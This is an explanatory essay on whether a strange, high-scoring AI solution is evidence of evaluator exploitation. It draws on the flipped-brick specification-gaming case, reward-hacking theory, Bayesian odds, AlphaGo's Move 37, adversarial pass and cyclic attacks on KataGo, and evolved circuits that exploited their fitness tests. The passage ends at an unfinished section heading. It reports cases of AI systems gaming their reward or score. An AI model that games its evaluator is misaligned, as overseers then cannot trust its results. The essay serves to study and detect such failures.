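# Whether the Strangeness of an AI Solution Is Evidence That It Exploits Its Evaluator

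## What it means for a solution to be strange, and how that could be evidence

Many AI systems find solutions by generating candidates, getting a score for each, and either keeping the ones that score well or learning to produce more like them. Occasionally a solution scores well, sometimes better than any human has, but makes no sense to experts in the subject. They may see a pointless move, a misshapen part, or pages of symbols that nobody can follow.

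An AI system that produces a strange, high-scoring solution may have found something that works but that people do not yet understand. Or it may have found a fault in the evaluator, in which case the high score is worthless. Engineers will lose real advances if they reject every strange solution, but they will eventually build on a mistake if they always trust the score. It would help them to know whether strangeness itself makes a fault more likely.

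A *solution* is whatever the AI system submits for scoring, such as a move, a design, a program, a proof or a plan. The *evaluator* is whatever scores it, such as a test suite, a simulator, a learned model, a proof checker or a human judge. The *intended goal* is what people wanted when they set up the evaluator. A *genuine solution* scores well because it achieves the intended goal, while an *exploit* scores well because of a fault in the evaluator and does not achieve the goal.

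### The brick that the robot turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When only finished stacks earned a reward, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never stacks a brick. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including grasping the first brick. Because a grasp is hard to express as a number, their published reward counts a brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that the arm must be holding it. At one point while designing these rewards, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm flipped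 the brick over.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an essay for the AI company DeepMind, explain why flipping the red brick earned reward. The reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick put that face on top. The flip is a solution that exploits its evaluator, the reward function, because it earns reward without achieving the intended goal of a red brick sitting on a blue one. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which found a behavior that the specification rewarded. A fuller specification would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but it is easy to forget one such condition. Krakovna and colleagues add that the problem can grow as algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution,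 far from the intended one, that a weak algorithm would have missed.

People also want these systems to have this ability to find unexpected answers. Krakovna and colleagues therefore place surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at the bad end and Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, at the good end. They write of the solutions on this spectrum that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

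That sounds too strong for the brick example, since anyone who watches the video can see that the arm has not stacked anything. But they can see this only because the goal is easy to check by eye. When people cannot check the goal directly, they have to rely on the evaluator, whose reliability is in question.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Almost every evaluator has faults to find. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), compare a proxy reward, which a system optimises, with a true reward, which captures what people want. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

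$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi'),$$

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real outcome worse. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, only trivial pairs are safe: either one of the rewards is constant, or the two rank every policy identically. The definition is very strict, since a single bad pair of policies is enough to make an evaluator hackable. And a hackable evaluator can still give a high score to a perfectly good solution,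 so the theorem does not settle any particular case.

Researchers use different working definitions for particular cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly. "Not intended" has to mean something closer to "unwanted" than "unforeseen" here, because nobody at DeepMind intended Move 37 in particular, and the second meaning would make every real discovery an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks for AI agents, counts an exploit attempt when an agent's commands show it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The robot arm's flip, which involved no plan to cheat anyone, fits that definition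 less well.

No definition removes the grey area completely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that a task description in ordinary language tells an agent what to do without listing everything it may or may not do. Hidden tests help, but they miss some exploits. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting exploits, the agent can see only some of the tests. One would expect an exploit to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but some passed both. The researchers ended up reviewing every flagged solution by hand.

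### Strange compared with what

*Strangeness* is how improbable a solution is under a stated reference. The reference might be what human experts would have done, what an earlier version of the same system would have done, or what a *trusted policy* would have done, meaning a system whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* distinguishes novelty, which is how rarely a state occurs, from surprise, which is the mismatch between what an agent observes and what it expected. Strangeness can be measured as novelty, by tallying past solutions, or as surprise, by comparing the solution with a prediction of what an expert would do in the same position.

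Whether a solution is strange depends on what it is compared with. AlphaGo chose Move 37 even though it put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Human play also changes over time. The same article describes a replay of 300 years of human Go games, in which the players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that superhuman programs are now everywhere in serious study of the game. A move can therefore stop being strange within a few years even though its merit has not changed.

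The reference for judging strangeness can be another program instead of people. To look for unfamiliar chess ideas, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* takes two versions of the chess program AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, and selects positions where they choose different moves. This picks out what the program learned late in its training. Whether an idea is also new to human players is a separate and partly subjective question, because a new idea may be closely related to a familiar theme, such as sacrificing material.

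A solution's improbability is informative only when compared with that of other solutions of similar size. Any particular thousand-line program is extremely improbable under any realistic reference, just as any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The useful measure is how many of the similar-sized solutions the reference would produce are at least as improbable as this one.

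People call a solution strange for at least three reasons, and the reasons come apart.

*Strange form* is an unfamiliar move, shape or method. Experts would not have tried it, and perhaps cannot see what it is for.

A *strange score* is one that looks too good to be plausible. That judgment depends on a belief about how well anyone could do, and such beliefs vary a great deal in quality. Cole and colleagues estimated a performance ceiling for each of their tasks. Some ceilings are exact answers, such as every chess puzzle solved. Others are engineering bounds derived from hardware limits, and a few merely add a margin to the best known result, such as a concrete building 0.37% cheaper than the best known design. The team expects that agents may exceed some of these ceilings. A solution that beats the best known design by a little more than expected may be a good design, but a program that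 appears to run faster than its chip can fetch the data points to an error in the evaluator or in the calculation of the limit.

A solution is *unreadable* when it is too long or too tangled for anyone to follow. Unlike the other two kinds of strangeness, unreadability is both a possible sign of exploitation and an obstacle to checking for it. An expert can examine an odd-looking move and work out what it does, but no one can do this with an unreadable proof or program, so people have only the evaluator to rely on.

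Flipping the brick is strange in form, because no person asked to stack bricks would do it. But it earned only the ordinary reward for a grasp, and anyone can understand it at a glance. An alarm that responded only to implausible scores or unreadable solutions would have missed it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version in terms of odds, which suits a choice between two explanations:

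posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The hypothesis here is that a given high-scoring solution is an exploit. For simplicity, we treat every high-scoring solution as either an exploit or genuine.

The *prior odds* are the odds of an exploit before anyone takes the strangeness into account. They can rest on a *base rate*, the measured share of exploits among comparable solutions. Doctors reason this way when they start from how common a disorder is among patients like the one in front of them, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often exploits look strange than genuine solutions do:

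$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{strange} \mid \text{exploit})}{P(\text{strange} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

The vertical bar means "given that it is". In medical testing, the same fraction is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The *posterior odds* are the odds of an exploit once the strangeness is known.

Strangeness is evidence of an exploit only if exploits are more likely to be strange than legitimate solutions are. If both are equally likely to be strange, strangeness is not evidence either way, and if legitimate solutions are more likely to be strange, it is mild evidence against an exploit. A solution's improbability is therefore not enough by itself to suggest an exploit. For example, a move that experts would make once in 10,000 games is no evidence of a fault if good moves of that kind are just as rare among experts as bad ones.

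Philosophers have faced a version of this problem in asking what makes an event surprising, since improbable things happen all the time and most surprise nobody. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) reports Paul Horwich's answer that a surprising event must also be more probable under some alternative assumption that is not itself extremely improbable. The article rejects this as a definition of surprise, but the condition still fits Bayes' rule well as a guide to evidence. For a solution's strangeness to be evidence that it exploits its evaluator, a fault in the evaluator must be plausible beforehand and must make that kind of strangeness more likely than a real advance would.

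Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of high-scoring solutions in some field are exploits, and that 60% of exploits look strange, compared with 10% of genuine solutions. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6, so the odds that a strange-looking solution is an exploit are 6:9, up from 1:9 before considering its strangeness. This raises the probability of an exploit from 10% to 40%.

Suppose that out of 1,000 high-scoring solutions, 100 are exploits and 60 of those look strange. The other 900 are genuine, and 90 of those look strange. Then 60 of the 150 strange solutions, or 40%, are exploits.

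Strangeness is decent evidence in this example because it raises the probability of an exploit from 10% to 40%. That is plenty to justify a closer look, but the strange solution is still more likely to be genuine than not. Someone who hears only that exploits look strange six times as often as genuine solutions may conclude that a strange solution is almost certainly an exploit. That is the base-rate fallacy, which here means mistaking the strength of the new evidence for the final probability.

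Strange form, strange scores and unreadability each have their own likelihood ratio, and there is no reason to expect the three ratios to be similar. When a solution is strange in several ways, multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among exploits and among genuine solutions separately, one kind of strangeness does not make another more likely. An unfamiliar method will often be hard to read as well, so multiplying would count much of the same evidence twice.

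Whether strangeness is evidence of an exploit, and how worrying it is, therefore depends on three quantities: the prior probability of an exploit, how often exploits look strange, and how often genuine solutions do. Collections of famous exploits are a poor guide to all three because they leave out genuine solutions and tend to leave out exploits that looked normal. The best-known catalogue, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, calls its category "somewhat vague" and restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks", so an exploit that looked like ordinary good work had little chance of being included.

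## Board games: Deep Blue's random move, AlphaGo's Move 37 and the attacks on KataGo

Board games have two evaluators of very different quality. The rules determine who won a finished game, and a player can hardly get credit for an unearned win. During the game, a program chooses its moves by estimating who is ahead, using a formula or a neural network that may be badly wrong. A strange move can be a good one that people do not yet appreciate, a bad one that a faulty estimate recommended, or, like Deep Blue's most famous strange move, one chosen at random.

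### A rook move that no evaluator had chosen

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, though he won the first game. By move 44 of that game, two of his pawns were advancing side by side towards the far end of the board, where a pawn can become a queen. Deep Blue could have delayed them by giving check with a rook. Instead it moved the rook to Kasparov's edge of the board, and its team resigned after his next move.

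The engineers blame a bug. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts, Robert Hyatt at first called the idea of a random move nonsense. He changed his mind when another participant quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips. According to Hsu, Deep Blue was going to give the check, but a bug made it play something else. The same bug, in how the program handled its time limit, had already caused a random move in a training game, where a smaller version of the machine gave up a pawn for nothing. A colleague fixed it that night. Murray Campbell, another of the designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random, as Klint Finley reported in *Wired*.

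If this account is right, the bug bypassed the evaluator, so the rook move was not chosen for a high score and was neither an exploit nor a genuine solution. Malfunction is therefore a third explanation for a strange output, and an observer who sees only the move, and not its score, cannot rule it out.

Silver argues that Kasparov mistook the move for a sign of deep calculation. A machine that passes up an obvious check may have calculated that the check loses anyway. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, repeats Silver's line that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". He also reprints 1997 notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, which follow the consequences of the check as far as move 60. Few people could have worked that out at the board, so it was hard to refute the idea that the machine had. Hyatt seems to have made the same mistake. Another participant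 reminded him that he had first defended the rook move as possibly the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have taken an extremely deep search.

Sources disagree about whether the move harmed Kasparov. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston reports Silver's view that it badly shook his confidence, but adds that nobody will ever fully understand how it affected his play. Hyatt calls the idea speculation. He remembers that Kasparov was grinning after game 1 but not after game 2. An account from the University of Alberta (1997), dated less than three weeks after the match, also identifies game 2 as the one that bothered him.

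### The quiet moves of game 2

Deep Blue played White in game 2. On move 36 it could have used its queen to go after two pawns. Nunn writes in his notes that most programs, including two leading commercial ones, immediately went for the material, and that this would have given Kasparov considerable counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, and on move 37 it prevented the counterplay by moving a bishop to a central square. Kasparov lost the game. He thought this play was too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a strong human player had intervened.

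*Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win*, a 2012 article from The Verge, places the bug in game 1, as does Hsu's book. Some press accounts, including Finley's, use the bug to explain the suspicious play in game 2, and TIME suggests the same, but the machine's log for that game shows an ordinary choice by score. In the log entry for move 37, which Hyatt posted, Deep Blue ranked a queen move first at search depths 9 and 10, with scores of 53 and 55. At depth 11 the queen move's score fell to 32, and a bishop move replaced it with a score of 37. Hyatt then gave the position to the chess program Crafty, which dropped the queen move after about six seconds and settled on the bishop move within half a minute.

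The move that looked too human for a machine had a mundane explanation. Kasparov believed that the queen move won a pawn, but a slightly deeper search showed that it did not. The pawn exchange on move 36 is also less mysterious now, because later analysis with stronger programs, in ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found it very strong but not the only good move.

Deep Blue made a mistake in game 2 that Kasparov missed. On move 44 it moved its king to the wrong one of two squares, and Nunn's notes give a line in which Kasparov could then have forced a draw. He resigned one move later, and friends told him about the draw the next morning. A participant in Hyatt's discussion suggests that Kasparov's side had overestimated the machine, which would help explain why he resigned a game he could have drawn. The mistake aroused no suspicion, although sound moves in the same game did.

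### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Shoulder hits were familiar, but AlphaGo played this one further from the edge than people normally do.

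Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere because he assumed that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Over the next few minutes, the experts first suspected a slip, then couldn't understand the move, then recalled that such moves were supposed to be bad, and finally wondered whether it might be good. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, and it went on to win the game.

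Move 37 became the standard example of a machine finding a brilliant idea that no person would consider. David Wu, the main developer of the later and stronger Go program KataGo, takes a more modest view. He reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so a program can now find it by something like instinct. The lines of play that follow are not complicated, and any strong player can see the shapes they lead to, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition to judge this kind of position.

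Wu also says that the move did not decide the game. Modern programs evaluate the position about the same before and after it, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about equally good. He would put Move 37 on a continuum with the surprising moves that top professionals sometimes find and most strong amateurs would never consider.

A recent network thus assigns the same move about 2,500 times the probability that AlphaGo's model of human play did. The move is unremarkable for a strong program, although it was extraordinary by the standards of human play.

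Wu's check is not fully independent, because KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors did, and such programs can share a blind spot. However, the worst known blind spot involves large rings of stones, and there were none on the board at move 37. Wu's verdict also requires only that KataGo be roughly right that several moves were about equally good. Move 37 therefore looks like a genuine solution, though a less spectacular one than its reputation suggests.

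### AlphaGo after Lee's move 78

Three days later, Lee won game 4, his only win of the match. The winning move was his move 78, which wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported during the game that the mistake came at move 79. At that point AlphaGo's network estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. Hassabis said the estimate fell sharply only at about move 87.

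AlphaGo then made a series of moves that looked at least as odd as Move 37 but gained nothing, and it eventually resigned. The usual explanation is that programs that maximise their estimated chance of winning play like this once they are losing. Sound moves all lead to a narrow defeat, so the program gives a higher score to a crude threat, which has a small chance of winning because the opponent might overlook it.

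A fault in AlphaGo's evaluator led to Move 79. The network estimated a 70% chance of winning when the position was already going wrong, and the estimate didn't reflect the problem for eight moves. A commentator who had learned from Move 37 to give AlphaGo the benefit of the doubt would have been wrong this time. One who treated strange moves as a sign of error would have done little better, because the silliest moves came after the decisive mistake.

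Wu's general description of Go programs fits both Move 37, which was a quiet move, and Lee's move 78, which started a fight. He considers the programs fantastically good at quiet positions, where many plausible moves differ slightly in value, and weakest in sharp fights that require exact calculation. Professionals still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in such fights, but he says it is unheard of for them to win by better judgment in quiet play.

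### Two ways to beat KataGo

AlphaGo's failure in game 4 depended on an exceptional move by an exceptional player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to find such failures automatically in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Given a position, KataGo's neural network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries out continuations, using the probabilities to choose which to explore and the win estimate to judge the resulting positions. Search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines per move. Even without any search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe, and with 4,096 visits it is well beyond any human.

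Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. While searching, it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not inspect the network's weights, and it could make only legal moves. It first played against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

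The first result was the *pass attack*. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, and passed. KataGo, far ahead by any human standard, also passed, which ended the game because two passes in a row end a game of Go. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. But programs use automatic scoring. Under the rules in force, stones stay on the board unless they are certain to die whatever either side does, and an empty region that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody. The scattered stones therefore cancelled almost all of KataGo's territory, and the adversary won with the territory in its corner.

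The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13% of the computation spent on KataGo. When KataGo searched just 8 positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary used considerable computation to simulate KataGo's search as well. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch introduced a smaller fault, because the program could no longer pass in some standoffs where passing is the right move, since whoever moves first loses stones.

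The team then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and this training produced the *cyclic attack*. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in a ring around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A group is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo's network rates such rings as almost impossible to capture, so KataGo does not defend in time and loses the ring and the game.

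Against the patched KataGo without search, the cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits, KataGo still lost 95.7% of the time. The unpatched version lost 97.3%, so the patch was not the cause. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Search helps less than one might expect because the same faulty network evaluates every line of play that doesn't reach the end of the game.

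During these games KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### Which of the attacks is an exploit

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted the pass attack was a real exploit of KataGo, because it works only under computer scoring. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and received as an input. Those rules were at least as common as any other set in its training, although KataGo's author put them at only a few per cent of the data, or 10 to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details that should not matter here. Wang and colleagues also say they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for playing in a human style, which might otherwise have led it to pass out of politeness.

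Both sides have a point, because whether the pass attack is an exploit depends on the intended goal. The attack is a genuine solution if the goal is to win under the stated rules, since it does win, and KataGo's loss comes from a mistake in its own play. If the goal is to win at Go as people play it, the attack exploits a fault in the automatic scoring, which awards the game to the side that any human referee would call the loser. This is the only case here in which the result of a finished game is open to argument.

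In the cyclic attack, the adversary actually captures KataGo's stones and wins under any version of the rules. If the goal is to beat KataGo, the attack is also a genuine solution.

If the goal is to play Go well, both attacks fail, because human amateurs beat both adversaries. Each adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs who could not win a game against any professional beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues treat this circle as a sign that a program has found a specific weakness instead of becoming strong. It is a much better test than strangeness, because a stronger program with a bizarre style would also win in ways that nobody understood, but it would not lose to amateurs. The win rate against a single opponent is therefore a faulty evaluator of strength, even though each win is real.

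In these games, KataGo builds the ring and neglects to defend it because its network scores the resulting positions highly. Since those moves lose the game, they are exploits of KataGo's own evaluator, although no one designed KataGo to exploit anything and it gained nothing by doing so. The same is true of AlphaGo's move 79. Any system that picks its actions by an imperfect evaluator's scores will sometimes pick an action because the evaluator scored it too highly.

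Other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players would struggle to win even 1%. A human can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time with no computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

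### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began to fix the problem in December 2022 by starting some of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would hold against newly trained adversaries.

Their second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a professional-strength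 Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

All three defences failed against new attacks, though not equally badly.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 network) | Gift attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
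| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Iterated adversarial training gave KataGo some protection, since the separately trained adversary rarely won once KataGo searched more positions per move. But training that adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the program it attacked. The result for the vision transformer suggests that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program playing against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which never exploits it.

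To a human player, the ring attacks differ only in minor details and are all easy to defend against, but KataGo's network did not generalise from one to the next. Defending against any single, fixed attack took little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might solve this problem. However, finding attacks takes much more computation, 18 times as much as the defences in the arms race.

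In the *gift attack*, KataGo gives the adversary two stones for no good reason. It apparently plays as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues call the gift strange because KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input, and because the sacrifice would not have helped even if the recapture had been legal. The experts to whom the move looked senseless were therefore right.

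### What an expert watching live could infer

A strange move shows that the program is not choosing as a human expert would. To conclude that the move is a mistake, an onlooker also needs to know how often the program makes mistakes, and strong programs make few. Suppose that a program blunders on one move in 100, and that half of its blunders and 2% of its sound moves look strange to experts. Strangeness then has a high likelihood ratio, 25, as evidence of a blunder. Yet out of 10,000 moves, 50 would be strange blunders and 198 would be strange but sound, so about 80% of the strange moves would be sound. Redmond's first reaction to Move 37 was reasonable, since people do relay moves wrongly. But once he knew that AlphaGo had chosen the move, it was probably sound.

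The real ratio is unknown. The moves in this section are famous because they were strange, and nobody has counted the thousands of odd-looking and ordinary-looking moves around them.

An expert can judge a strange move better by considering the kind of position it was played in. Go programs judge quiet positions better than people do. They are weakest in sharp fights, where a person can check a strange move by calculating. Chess programs in 1997 had almost the opposite strengths. They calculated well but planned poorly, which is why Deep Blue's quiet bishop move looked so suspicious to Kasparov. An expert therefore has to know the particular system's strengths, which change as systems develop.

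The program's confidence is a poor guide in the cases that matter. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was about 70% when it made the losing mistake, and KataGo's was above 99% while its ring was dying. A live audience that could see these numbers would have been reassured. An amateur who ignored them and counted the ring's remaining empty points would have seen the danger, but it is hard to overrule a program that beats every professional.

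The final result is sound evidence about the game as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any single move. Deep Blue was already in trouble when it played the random rook move, so the loss does not prove that the move was bad. AlphaGo won game 2, but according to Wu, several alternatives to Move 37 would have left it in about as good a position. Testing a single move requires playing on from that move and from its alternatives many times, preferably against opponents that do not share the program's blind spots.

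## Evolved circuits, antennas and simulated creatures

The rules of a board game determine who won, but an engineer designing a circuit or an antenna must score candidates with an instrument or a simulator that covers only some of the conditions the design will meet in use. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers who used evolutionary algorithms for such work got some of the strangest solutions on record.

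*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares evolutionary algorithms to horse breeding. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, each stored as a string of data that serves as its genome. The evaluator, called a *fitness function*, scores every candidate. The algorithm copies the better ones, changes the copies at random, often mixes parts of two parents, and scores the new generation. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, some candidates may score very well. The algorithm doesn't favor familiar designs unless the engineer builds in that preference, and the score is its only information about the intended goal.

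### A circuit that needed unconnected cells

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry can be rearranged by software. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours, and a genome of 1,800 bits fixed the settings of all 100. The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

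The task would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate ran on the real chip and received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Its score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to calibrate this score carefully, because otherwise circuits that merely passed the input to the output would have earned a little credit through small measurement effects, and the search would have got stuck on them. The run took two to three weeks. Around generation 2,550 the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", but by about generation 4,100 the best circuit's output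 was clean.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them one after another at a constant value and left each one that way if the circuit still worked. He could not do this to 32 of the cells without harming performance. Some of these had no wired path to the output. One such cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding the cell constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, add that the circuit's timing depended on a subtle analogue effect, possibly stray capacitance, which changed its internal delays according to the input frequency.

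During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C and cooled it to 23.5 °C. At either extreme, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

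Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across a 10 °C range and slightly less well outside it. It has since gained a reputation for being more fragile. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of the particular chip.

Neither "exploit" nor "genuine solution" describes the circuit well. It did tell the tones apart, and the instrument measured its output correctly. But engineers normally expect a chip design to work on every chip of the same type and at any permitted temperature. Thompson's evaluator tested each candidate in one corner of one chip, in one room, and the search produced a circuit suited to those conditions. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the goal. Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with all the physical behaviour of the silicon, and the circuit succeeded at that. For a manufacturer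 who wanted to sell the circuit, the same evaluator would have been faulty, because it left out conditions that customers would encounter.

The unwired cells were a sign that the circuit might be fragile, but they were not evidence of cheating. Chip makers guarantee the logic and the wiring but not stray coupling between neighbouring cells, so a circuit that relies on such coupling will probably be sensitive to heat and to small differences between cells. Thompson proposed changing the evaluator to score each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit tailored to one chip would no longer score well.

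### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell describe an experiment with a much clearer exploit. Layzell had built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal. Conventional oscillators get their timing from capacitors, but Layzell supplied none.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Layzell's first attempts, which rewarded only oscillation, failed because the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also gave credit for the strength of the output, even if it was just noise:

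$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{min}}{f_{max}}\left(f_{target} - |f_{target} - f|\right)$$

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, and *k* a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, so it rewards a steady frequency. A circuit with an output below 60 Hz scored only *a*, because Layzell did not want to reward the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

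He had foreseen one outside signal, but not the radio waves from nearby computers. An oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits produced a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying these radio waves, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the board served as the aerial. Such a circuit would have been useless as an oscillator anywhere else, and it scored well because the measuring period was short and amplification earned credit.

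Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency, and these were about as hard to understand as the radios. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. When the team simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had bred circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he was using to examine them.

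An engineer looking at the circuit diagrams could not have picked out the radios by their strangeness, because the real oscillators were also baffling. Layzell found the radios by observing the output for longer than the evaluator had measured it. Although the radio had failed as an oscillator, Bird and Layzell welcomed it as a discovery, because they study how new senses evolve and the circuit had acquired an aerial without anyone planning it.

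### The bent paper clip that flew

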